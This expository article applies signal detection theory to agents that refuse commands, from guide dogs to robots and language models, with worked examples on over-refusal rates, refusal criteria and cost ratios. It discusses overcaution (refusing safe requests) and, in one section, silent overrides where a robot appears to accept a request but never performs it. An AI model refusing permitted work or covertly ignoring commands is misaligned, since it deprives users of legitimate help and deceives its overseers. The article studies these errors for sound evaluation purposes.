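# Measuring false overrides and missed overrides in agents that may refuse commands

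## What counts as a wrong refusal and a wrong compliance

Guide dog schools train their dogs to ignore commands that would put the handler in danger, which they call intelligent disobedience. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler at a street crossing listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn on red or run the light, and stays where it is if crossing is unsafe. Some robots and software agents can now also refuse, block or replace a person's commands. Such an agent can err by refusing a command it should have carried out or by carrying out one it should have refused.

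Guide dogs can make both errors. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a guide dog school's lecture for handlers, describes a drill for keeping a dog alert. The handler waits at a quiet side road for a car and gives an ordinary "Forward" just before the car pulls in front. The dog should disobey, and gets gentle praise when it does. Some dogs become over-aware and begin to "stick" at curbs, which is a wrong refusal, and the handler should then drop the drill for a few days. Wrong compliance can develop when a handler habitually steps off the curb while giving the command. The dog learns that an instant response is what counts, and its traffic responses eventually break down.

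An *override* occurs when the agent knowingly refuses, blocks or replaces a command. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent overrode the command and whether it should have.

| | The agent complies | The agent overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **It should carry out the command** (the road is clear) | Correct compliance: the dog crosses | False override: the dog sticks at the curb |
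| **It should refuse the command** (a car is coming) | Missed override: the dog steps out | Correct override: the dog stays put |

The layout is that of signal detection theory, the statistics of picking a signal out of noise. Danger is the signal, so a correct override is a hit, a missed override is a miss and a false override is a false alarm. Each error has its own rate, and each rate its own denominator:

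- false override rate = false overrides ÷ all commands the agent should have carried out
- missed override rate = missed overrides ÷ all commands the agent should have refused

A dog can achieve a missed override rate of zero by never leaving the curb, or a false override rate of zero by always walking, so neither rate alone measures judgement. Both are needed to separate how well an agent distinguishes commands it should refuse from commands it should follow (its discrimination, d′) from how readily it refuses (its criterion, c).

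### Three sources of the idea

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) gave a robot a procedure for rejecting directives. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether it would violate a norm. They demonstrated the procedure on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a table. When told to walk forward at the table's edge, the robot declined because there was no support ahead. When told again, it objected that this was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you", which met an exception to the rule that had blocked the order. The robot agreed, and when ordered again, it walked off the edge.

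*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) puts such machines into a wider class of "rebel agents", which can object to or reject goals that others assign them, or challenge those others' attitudes and behaviour. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) lists ethics, safety and the correct execution of tasks among the purposes such agents could serve. Much of this class does not involve commands. Aha and Coman call the part that does "non-compliance", where the agent rejects a request to adjust its own behaviour, and they give Briggs and Scheutz's robot as an example.

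Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, went back to the guide dog and asked what a robot would need in order to replace it. Their case is a handler who does not know that a car is approaching and insists on crossing with "hop up", the usual command for getting a stalled dog to move. They break the robot's task into five steps:

1. *Global objectives*: hold standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe.
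2. *Local objectives*: work out what the handler wants now, here a destination.
3. *Plan recognition*: work out how the handler means to get there, since there may be several crossings nearby.
4. *Consistency check*: judge whether the command conflicts with the standing goals.
5. *Mediation*: if it does, decide what to do, which might mean waiting for the car to pass or leading the handler to another crossing.

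The steps are useful for diagnosis because the same error can have different causes. A robot may block a safe route because it mistakes which crossing the handler means, or because it reads the plan correctly but overrates the danger. Mirsky and Stone exclude hard safety limits, such as one that stops a wheelchair from driving into a wall, from intelligent disobedience because they involve no reasoning about the user's goal. The exclusion matters less for counting errors, since a wheelchair that stops at a harmless ramp has still made a false override, however simple the mechanism.

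### Who says the command was wrong, and on what information

The agent's behaviour settles which column of the table a case falls in. The row depends on somebody else's verdict, the *reference label*, which states whether the agent should have carried out the command. In the Pilot Dogs drill the handler fixes the label by choosing the moment to speak. In a simulation the designer writes it into the rules. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model handler and dog as two players and sort every possible action into goal-reaching, harmful or other. The handler can tell only whether an action reaches the goal, while the dog can tell all three apart. The dog's payoffs then follow the table: +1 for blocking a harmful action, −1 for blocking a harmless one, −1 for obeying into harm and 0 for obeying otherwise. (Equal penalties for the two errors are a simplification,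 as being hit by a car is worse than waiting at an empty road.)

Outside a game, harm is a matter of probability, so the evaluator has to choose whether to label a decision by what the agent could have known when it received the command or by what happened afterwards. Suppose that with a car at a certain distance, three in ten crossings end in a collision, and that a guide dog obeys "forward" ten times in exactly those conditions. Three times the car hits the dog and its handler, and seven times the driver brakes. Judged by outcome, the dog made three missed overrides and seven correct compliances, even though it did the same thing every time and only the drivers' behavior differed. Judged by the information available at the curb, it made ten missed overrides.

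Outcome labels have a second defect, which is worse for anyone measuring both errors. If the dog stays put, nobody learns what would have happened if it had crossed. An evaluator can score the outcome of a compliance but mostly can't do so for an override, so a count based on accidents will include some of the missed overrides and almost none of the false ones.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, use both kinds of measure in their benchmark EED Gym, which simulates a robot receiving commands of uncertain risk. They decide whether a refusal was justified by comparing the command's true risk with a threshold, before any outcome. Their main safety figure, however, counts a risky command only if the robot obeyed it and harm followed. A rule that obeyed every command therefore scored 70.2% unsafe, although it complied with 100% of the risky ones. In their stress tests, the chance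 that a risky compliance ends in harm ranges from 0.10 to 0.95, so the same rule would average about 10% unsafe in one condition and 95% in another. The scores of 1.3% to 1.9% for their trained robots, on the simulated people they trained with, therefore understate how often those robots obeyed a risky command.

A label based on "what could have been known" must also specify who could have known it. In EED Gym the robot receives a noisy estimate of the risk, but the label uses the true value, so a robot that acts sensibly on a bad reading can still be marked wrong. That is fair when deciding whether to buy the whole machine, sensors included, but not when judging its decision rule alone. The threshold in EED Gym also shifts with the simulated person's trust and mood, so commands with the same risk can get different labels because of how the robot behaved earlier.

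In Briggs and Scheutz's tabletop exchange, the label changes for a better reason, because the robot receives new information. The promise "I will catch you" turned "walk forward" from a command the robot should refuse into one it could reasonably carry out. The robot could not check the promise. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz later called the robot "credulous" and conceded that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. If the person had stepped back instead of catching it, a label based on the outcome would record a missed override, whereas a label based on the robot's information would depend on whether a promise from that person was good evidence.

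### When the disagreement is about values

Aha and Coman trace most rebellion to a difference in the parties' information. Often one party lacks a plain fact. In another of Briggs and Scheutz's examples, a distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that the robot is still in the kitchen, and the robot pours the oil onto a hot stove. An easy test for such cases is to tell the person the fact and see whether they still want the command carried out. This owner would withdraw it at once, so an override serves the owner's wishes, and hardly anyone would dispute labelling it correct.

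Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows literal orders. But the robot does worse when it has the wrong model of what the person cares about, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

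The test fails when the person already knows everything relevant. One of the ten examples in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) is a robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. The owner knows this and still wants the beer. Whether the refusal is a false override or a correct one depends on whose values are used to label it, and observing the scene further will not settle the question.

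Slavkovik and colleagues try to settle which refusals a user may overrule. In their summary table, users may overrule refusals made on ethical or legal grounds or for the user's own safety, but not refusals that protect bystanders, who have not consented to the risk. Yet when they discuss a robot guide dog at a crossing, where the danger is to the user, they say the user should not be able to force the machine to obey. These positions are hard to reconcile, and if one team of specialists can arrive at both, a panel of ordinary judges will disagree too. An evaluator can at least publish who set the labels and score the disputed commands under each verdict instead of averaging the verdicts.

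### Between obeying and refusing

A test that records every response as "obeyed" or "refused" needs a rule for each kind of response that is not clearly either. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* tells handlers that a dog may react to a car by stopping, backing up, holding its pace, speeding up or just watching, and that all of these are appropriate. EED Gym gives its robot seven actions: comply, four styles of refusal, ask for clarification, and propose an alternative. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed clarification and alternatives, F1, which combines the share of the robot's refusals that were justified with the share of cases where it should have refused and did, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

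The most contested response to score is a question. Mirsky and Stone count it as a success when a robot resolves a conflict by talking, and they propose measuring how often it does so without disobeying. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for software agents built on language models, gives full credit on its should-abstain tasks for either refusing or asking for clarification. But Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, point to experiments in which a robot that asked for clarification of an improper command, instead of rejecting it, could have a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders. A question also takes time, which matters little at a curb but may matter a lot in a moving car. The sensible rule is to score what the agent does after the answer, and to log needless questions separately as delay.

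When an agent proposes an alternative, whether it has overridden the command depends on whether it waits for an answer. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but suggests another route because it recognises that this one leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. Suggesting the other route and waiting is asking a question, but setting off along it without an answer replaces the command and is therefore an override. Alternatives also deserve credit that cannot be recorded in the four-outcome table. Hornig and Mirsky describe "safety traps", situations from which no harmless action leads to the goal. An agent in one can keep a perfect record by correctly blocking harmful commands forever, while the person never reaches the goal.

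When an agent complies with only part of a command, the evaluator has to judge each part separately. Suppose the user of a powered wheelchair orders it to cross a busy road at full speed, and it crosses at half speed. If half speed was safe and full speed was not, the chair correctly complied with the order to cross and correctly overrode the order about speed. If full speed was also safe, slowing down was a false override, though a mild one. The evaluator has to decide in advance how large a departure from the command counts as an override, or they will classify small departures in whichever way suits the result.

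In a *silent override*, the agent changes or weakens an order without telling the person who gave it. Briggs and colleagues discuss robots that appear to accept an improper request but never perform it. They object that this may amount to deception, and that it gives people a false picture of the machine and makes them lose trust in it once they find out. Silent overrides also make the data less accurate. An evaluator who reads only the agent's replies will record a silent false override as correct compliance and a silent correct override as a missed override. The remedy is to score what the agent did and record separately whether it disclosed this.

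### Refusing, failing and forgetting

The word "knowingly" in the definition of an override excludes many cases that only look like overrides. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, argue that an agent must have some understanding of an instruction to disobey it. Mirsky's example of a case without this understanding is a factory arm that stops its routine because of a faulty motor. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise treat a robot that brings no sandwich because its battery is empty as a separate case. Usage varies, however. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, observe that the rebel-agent framework also covers disobedience by misunderstanding, which their own five steps leave out.

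An observer may not be able to see the difference. The tabletop robot's two refusals sounded alike, but the robot reached them by different processes. On the first order, it adopted the goal, and its walking routine switched on the sonar, found no surface and reported failure. By the second order, the robot had stored the fact that there was no surface, and it rejected the goal on safety grounds before trying.

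In language-model agents, deliberate refusals are even harder to tell from mistakes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a model that does simple arithmetic itself although its instructions require it to call a calculator tool. The model may have treated the call as unnecessary or lost track of the instruction, and a correct answer is consistent with both.

The knowledge requirement applies only to overrides. An agent that walks into danger without noticing it has still made a missed override, because its ignorance makes the person no safer. If an agent stands still because it did not hear the command, it has not overridden anything, and the case should be counted separately as a failure. Otherwise an incompetent agent would look prudent, because it fails to carry out dangerous commands along with all the others. *AgentAbstain* guards against this by pairing each task the agent should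 decline with a nearly identical one it should perform. It reports how often the agent declines correctly among the pairs where it also completed the performable version, so an agent that can do neither task gets no credit for declining.

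## Separating good judgement from readiness to refuse

An agent can also look prudent just because it refuses a lot, like the dog that never leaves the curb. Signal detection theory offers a way to check for this. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among the other decisions it fits.

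### Evidence and the cut-off

The theory treats the agent as if it reduced everything it knows about a command to one number, the strength of the evidence that obeying would be dangerous. For a dog at the curb, that number might combine engine noise with movement at the edge of its view. The agent refuses if the number is above a cut-off and obeys if it is below.

Errors happen because the evidence is noisy. Unsafe commands produce higher numbers on average, but a quiet electric car may produce a low number, and a lorry idling in a driveway may produce a high one even though it isn't moving. On a graph, the numbers from safe and unsafe commands form two overlapping bell curves, with the unsafe curve further to the right. Wherever the cut-off falls within the overlap, some unsafe commands lie below it (missed overrides) and some safe ones lie above it (false overrides). Lowering the cut-off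 reduces missed overrides but adds false ones. To reduce both, the agent needs evidence that better separates safe commands from unsafe ones.

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between them. An evaluator usually can't see the evidence inside the agent, but can work out both numbers from how often it refuses:

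- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of unsafe commands that the agent refuses, and the false alarm rate is the false override rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. An agent with a d′ of 0 refuses safe and unsafe commands equally often. When c is 0, the false override and missed override rates are equal. A negative c means the agent leans towards refusing.

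### Two agents with the same judgement

Consider two agents facing the same set of commands.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands refused | 90% | 98% |
| Safe commands refused | 10% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.282 − (−1.282) = 2.56 | 2.054 − (−0.524) = 2.58 |
| c | 0 | −0.76 |

B is hardly better than A at recognising danger, and if its developers raised its cut-off, it would behave almost exactly like A. But an evaluator who tests only unsafe commands will find that B misses 2% of them and A misses 10%, and will probably conclude that B is much safer. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of item and compute an accuracy score from it. The percentage of correct decisions can also mislead. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe commands, A scores 90% and B scores 84%, which wrongly suggests that A has better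 judgement.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every trade-off open to an agent with a given d′. It plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves from one extreme to the other. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the ROC curve follows

hit rate = Φ[z(false alarm rate) + d′]

where Φ reverses z and turns a position back into a proportion. A and B sit at different points on what is nearly the same curve. So does an agent that refuses only 70% of unsafe commands and 2% of safe ones. The area under the curve is Φ(d′/√2), about 0.97 for all three agents. If someone picked one safe and one unsafe command at random, the unsafe one would produce the stronger evidence 97% of the time.

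The formulas fail when an agent makes no errors of one kind, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of commands, separately for safe and unsafe commands. The corrected d′ depends on the number of commands tested. An agent with a perfect record on 20 safe and 20 unsafe commands gets a d′ of 3.96, and one with a perfect record on 200 of each gets 5.62. A very high d′ therefore reflects the number of commands tested as much as the agent's judgement.

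### When unsafe commands are rare

Prevalence, the share of commands that the agent should refuse, does not affect d′ or c, because the two rates used to calculate them have separate denominators. It does heavily affect people's experience of using the agent. Suppose A and B each receive 10,000 commands, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 90 | 98 |
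| Missed overrides | 10 | 2 |
| False overrides | 990 | 2,970 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 8% | 3% |
| The same share if half of all commands were unsafe | 90% | 77% |

The agents are as good as before, but safe commands now outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest false override rate produces far more false overrides than correct refusals. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* likewise points out that a sensitive rear-end collision alarm with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because collisions are so rare.

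Raising the cut-off is a poor solution. For half of its refusals to be correct at this prevalence, A would have to refuse just 0.5% of safe commands, and it would then refuse only about half of the unsafe ones. Other summary scores also change with prevalence. F1, which Kuzmenko and Shvai used for their simulated robots, would be 0.90 for A on a test where half the commands are unsafe and 0.15 where one in 100 is. In the second case, an agent that never refuses would make the right decision 99% of the time, compared with 90% for A.

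### Telling a model to be careful

Developers often try to make a language model safer by changing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured the effects of such changes in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family came in a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a default for uncertain cases.

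Each model received the same requests under every prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes safe requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Ten open models received all 850 requests (600 unsafe, 250 safe). Three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest because of cost.

The prompts mostly changed the criterion, c, rather than sensitivity, d′. Average c was 0.553 under the prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under those that put refusing first, and it was lower under the latter for all 13 models. Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ did not differ significantly across the three versions (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

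For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, switching from an answer-first to a refuse-first prompt would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. If one request in 100 is unsafe, the model would wrongly refuse about 36 more safe requests for each extra unsafe one it refused. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed override is relative to a false one.

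Something similar happens with people. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed how willing they were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

If a developer adds "Prioritize preventing harm over completing the task" to the prompt and the model then refuses more harmful requests, the developer has shown only that the model refuses more. To show that it judges better, they would also need to test safe requests and find a higher d′. In this study, d′ varied far more between models than between prompts. Model averages ranged from 0.98 to 4.08, although the highest came from one of the models tested on the small sample.

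The model may still be safer in the ordinary sense if it was too compliant to begin with. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, their counterpart to d′. They asked models whether to use a tool, for example a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They then made copies of four models, pushed the copies' internal activity towards acting, and trained the original models to imitate them. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points because all four models had been too reluctant to act. On other benchmarks, the accuracy of models that already acted too readily mostly fell or stayed the same.

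Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity (d′), and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. But the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks, so even a real rise in d′ on one test may not mean better judgement in general.

### A picture with nothing in it

A blank picture, unlike a system prompt, contains no advice about danger, so any change it causes in refusals cannot come from new information about the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. None of the requests mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models that accept both pictures and text, five of them with step-by-step reasoning both off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

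The image clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of the 22. In 10 settings the model refused more, and in 7 it refused less. Four models show how much the pattern varies (text only → with blank image):

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | 2.42 → 2.44 | 0.48 → −0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 1.53 → 1.19 | −0.52 → −1.25 |
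| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | 1.11 → 1.12 | 0.25 → 1.10 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | 1.76 → 1.01 | 0.92 → 1.21 |

With a white rectangle attached, Gemma refused many more harmful requests, but it also refused more than three times as many harmless ones, and its d′ hardly changed. A test using only harmful requests would have made this look like a large safety improvement. With the image, Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests as before and about as many harmless ones, so its refusals became less discriminating. The main effect across all 22 settings was a criterion shift, but d′ also fell in 8 settings and rose in 3, with no clear change in the other 11.

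Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. In 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison, filler text of the same length did not reproduce the shift. A second automated judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers, and its judgements showed a clear shift in 18 settings.

There is also evidence that the image acts on the decision to refuse. In 19 settings, the image came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so a later image cannot change how they have already processed the request, yet the criterion still shifted clearly in 14 settings. In one model, Zhang and colleagues measured how the image changed the internal state at the end of the input, on average, and added that change to requests without an image. Refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 44 to 65, while adding a random change of the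 same size gave 39 refusals. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the image also alters the model's assessment of harm.

A claim that a model is safe therefore holds only for the form of input the evaluators used. This could matter a good deal for robots, since a model that controls one may receive camera images with every command. However, the study did not test commands given to robots.

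### Assumptions behind the two numbers

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when an agent moves its cut-off, even though its judgement stays the same. For example, suppose the spread of the safe curve is 0.6 times that of the unsafe one. An agent that refuses 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe commands still has a d′ of 2.56. If it lowers its cut-off until it refuses 30% of safe commands, it will refuse 96% of unsafe ones, and its d′ will be 2.26. If it raises its cut-off until it refuses only 1% of safe commands, its d′ will be 2.98. Under this assumption, B would be a better judge than A, because at a false override rate of 30% B refuses 98% of unsafe commands and A would refuse only 96%.

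Yes-or-no decisions cannot reveal whether the widths are equal, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain. The evaluator needs graded responses, such as confidence ratings, which give several points on the ROC curve. They can then estimate the ratio of the spreads, s, and use a measure that allows for it:

d<sub>a</sub> = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, estimated the ratio for three small language models answering factual questions and found it was below 1 in all 42 conditions. The signal in that study was a correct answer, so the ratio for dangerous commands could be different, but it isn't safe to assume equal widths. In the system-prompt comparison, Gupta and Tanwisuth found a slightly higher d′ under answer-first prompts (2.46) than under prompts that asked for evidence (2.25). The answer-first prompts also produced the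 highest c, and a higher c alone can inflate d′ when the widths are unequal.

The theory also puts all danger on a single scale, but an agent may notice some dangers better than others. A household robot might refuse 99% of unsafe commands involving hot stoves, 50% of those involving mixed-up medicines and 5% of safe commands. Its d′ would then be 3.97 for stoves and 1.64 for medicines. Pooling equal numbers of the two kinds of unsafe command gives a d′ of 2.30, which is too low for stoves and too high for medicines.

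Even on one scale, an agent may not respond to how strong the evidence is. Dong and colleagues computed how much each tool would help or harm, and found that models responded to whether it helped, but none was reliably more likely to say yes to a very helpful action than to a slightly helpful one. For a model like that, c measures how often it refuses, but it is misleading to describe c as how much evidence the model requires. Dong and colleagues also checked 16 models with reversed questions, and in 4 of them most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No".

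Each trial should also be independent of the others. Gupta and Tanwisuth collected more than 2.4 million responses, but these came from repeating a much smaller set of requests under many prompts. Their check on requests common to all 13 models used only 8 unsafe requests, so one changed response moves the hit rate under a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues calculated their margins of error, they accounted for repetition by resampling whole requests, keeping each request's two answers together. That does not help when one trial changes the next, as with the guide dogs that become reluctant to leave curbs after too many traffic drills.

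Wrong reference labels usually make agents look worse than they are. If 5% of the labels are wrong in each direction, A's measured d′ falls from 2.56 to 2.16 and B's from 2.58 to 2.04, so two nearly equal agents appear to differ. The error is larger when unsafe commands are rare. If one command in 100 is unsafe and 1% of the safe commands are mislabelled as unsafe, about half of the commands labelled unsafe are really safe, and A's hit rate appears to be 50% instead of 90%.

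The evaluator can also misread the response. One human rater agreed with Gupta and Tanwisuth's automated judge on only 72 of 105 answers, and most of the disagreements were about whether the model had offered safe help instead.

Calculating d′ and c requires classifying every response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, so a clarifying question in response to a harmful request counts as a miss. This may partly explain why d′ was lower with prompts that encouraged clarification (2.28) than with answer-first prompts.

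How researchers count partial refusals can reverse a ranking of models. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%.

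### Comparing d′ between studies

Gondil's models had d′ values between 2.40 and 3.51, which look impressive next to most of those in the system-prompt study. The two sets of figures measure different things. For Gondil the signal is that the model will refuse, whether or not it should. A model that turned down every question about kitchen knives, and correctly predicted that it would, would earn a high d′ for knowing its own habits while making a false override each time. The meaning of c changes with the signal as well, and in one study its direction is the opposite of the one used here. (The results of *AgentAbstain*, which also reports both numbers, belong with the matched tasks that produced them.)

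| Study | Signal | Response counted as "yes" | A higher criterion means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | The request is unsafe | The model refuses | It refuses less |
| Zhang and colleagues | The request is harmful | The model refuses | It refuses less |
| Dong and colleagues | Acting is warranted | The model chooses to act | It acts less |
| Gondil | The model will refuse | It predicts a refusal | It predicts fewer refusals |

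Two studies that share a signal can still differ in how hard their commands are to judge. Suppose an evaluator replaces A's safe commands with ones that look riskier, moving the safe curve one standard deviation closer to the unsafe one. A keeps the same cut-off and still refuses 90% of unsafe commands, but it now refuses 39% of safe ones. Its d′ drops from 2.56 to 1.56 and its c from 0 to −0.5, so it appears to have become worse at judging and more eager to refuse. Dong and colleagues make the general point that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples.

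The harmless requests in the blank-image study are an extreme case because they come from a collection that models tend to refuse wrongly. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.4% of them with no image attached. That figure is a useful baseline for detecting a shift when something else changes, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would refuse an ordinary person's harmless requests.

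## How much worse is one error than the other

A refuse-first prompt that wrongly blocks 36 more safe requests for each extra unsafe one it stops may be worth using if the unsafe request could get someone killed, but probably not if the worst outcome is a rude email. To decide whether to use such a prompt, an evaluator needs a *harm ratio*, the harm of one missed override divided by the harm of one false override.

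### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a command is one the agent should refuse, given everything the agent can observe. Let C_missed be the cost of a missed override and C_false the cost of a false one, and suppose that correct responses cost nothing. Complying then has an expected cost of p × C_missed, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Overriding is cheaper when

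p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If the two errors are equally bad, the agent should override when the command is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a missed override is 20 times as bad as a false one, the threshold drops to 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that ratio, a guide dog is right to stay put whenever there is a 10% chance of a collision, even though nine out of ten of those stops will be unnecessary.

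The value of p already accounts for how rare unsafe commands are. If one command in 100 is unsafe, p starts at 1%. To raise p to 4.8%, what the dog sees and hears must be about five times as likely when a command is unsafe as when it is safe.

Agents A and B from the previous section show how much the ratio matters. Over 10,000 commands, 100 of them unsafe, A makes 990 false overrides and 10 missed ones, and B makes 2,970 and 2. Counting each false override as one unit, the totals are:

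| Cost ratio | Never refuse | Agent A | Agent B | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,972 | 9,900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,190 | 3,010 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,990 | 3,170 | 9,900 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 5,990 | 3,970 | 9,900 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 50,990 | 12,970 | 9,900 |

Which of the four agents does the least harm depends on how many times worse a missed override is than a false one. Below a ratio of 11, the agent that never refuses does the least harm. A does the least from 11 to about 248, B from there to about 3,465, and the agent that refuses everything above that. At a ratio of 20, B does more harm than the agent that never refuses, even though B stops 98% of unsafe commands.

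A single score shows which agent wins but not the ratio at which the winner would change. Showing results across the whole range of ratios lets people who disagree about the ratio check whether their disagreement affects the choice. If one expert says 30 and another says 150, both should choose A. If they say 100 and 500, their ratios lead to different choices, so they need to discuss the ratio further.

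The range also helps to separate poor judgement from a badly placed cut-off. At a ratio of 20, B's weighted error total is 1,820 units higher than A's. If their developers moved both cut-offs to the best position for that ratio, each agent would refuse about 75% of unsafe commands and 3% of safe ones, and their totals would be about 790 and 780 units. (This assumes bell curves of equal width.) Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from where the cut-offs are placed. The same calculation shows that A's present cut-off is ideal at a ratio of 99 and B's at about 710. Anyone who deploys B as it is therefore treats a missed override as about 710 times as bad as a false one, intentionally or not.

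### Adding the option to ask

There is only one threshold above because the agent has only two choices. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a gate that decides whether a robot controlled by a language model should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The gate estimates how likely the instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and picks the response with the lowest expected cost. For clear and unsafe instructions the costs are:

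| | Clear instruction | Unsafe instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

If the robot could only execute or refuse, it should refuse when the chance that the instruction is unsafe is above one in six. If it can also ask, it should execute only below 1/19 (about 5%), refuse only above 60%, and ask in between. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 lowers the execution threshold to 1/99 but leaves the refusal threshold at 60%, so the robot asks more often without refusing more often.

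Derner tested the gate on written instructions with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.83 when the model chose an action directly. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but it executed only 72% of the clear household ones, compared with 92% when the models chose directly.

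The results also show why one ratio of error weights is not enough. Derner compared the full gate with a simpler version that relied only on ten repeated answers from the model. On instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, the two had similar weighted errors when an unsafe execution had a weight of 5 (0.050 for the full gate and 0.059 for the simpler one). When the weight was 100, the simpler gate's weighted error was more than twice as high (0.224 against 0.091).

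### Where the costs come from

Derner acknowledges that his numbers are a preference, not an estimate, and that nobody has asked the operators of a real robot for their numbers.

The most obvious factor is severity. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked which failure would have the worst consequences and which the mildest. They then turned the choices into a scale and checked a sample against human annotations. A correct answer gains 1 unit and a needless refusal loses 2, since the user then has to turn to customer support or another system. If a wrong answer loses L units, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2) ÷ (1 + L). This threshold is 50% for L = 5 and 86% for L = 20.

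GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%, yet GPT-5 had slightly higher utility (0.735 against 0.730). GPT-5 declined 80% of the questions that had no proper answer, while Sol declined 62%. That difference could have put GPT-5 ahead even if every wrong answer had carried the same penalty, so the comparison is weak evidence that the severity of errors itself changes which model is best.

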